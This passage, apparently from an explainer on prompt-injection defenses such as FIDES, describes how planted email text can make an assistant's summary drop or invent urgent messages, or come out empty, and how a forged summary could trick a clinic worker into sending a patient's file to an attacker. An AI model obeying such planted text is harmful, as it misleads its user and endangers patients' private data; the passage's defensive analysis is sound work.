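None of these designs guarantees that an answer is correct. In Dana's request, planted text can't add a recipient or fetch the patient list, but it can still make the summary leave out an urgent message or invent one from a patient. Costa and colleagues mention an email that gets the model to produce an empty summary. When they counted successful attacks on FIDES, they excluded those that changed text without affecting the agent's actions or breaking a confidentiality rule.

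That is a fair way to count leaks, but it doesn't account for the person who reads the answer. Dana could read in a false summary that a hospital urgently needs a patient's file, with an address to send it to. If she believed it and sent the file herself, the policy might allow it because the request would come from a trusted user. The clinic could mark the summary as a stranger's words, or require her to confirm any new address by phone. It could also forbid the assistant from passing on anything derived from untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't summarize the messages.
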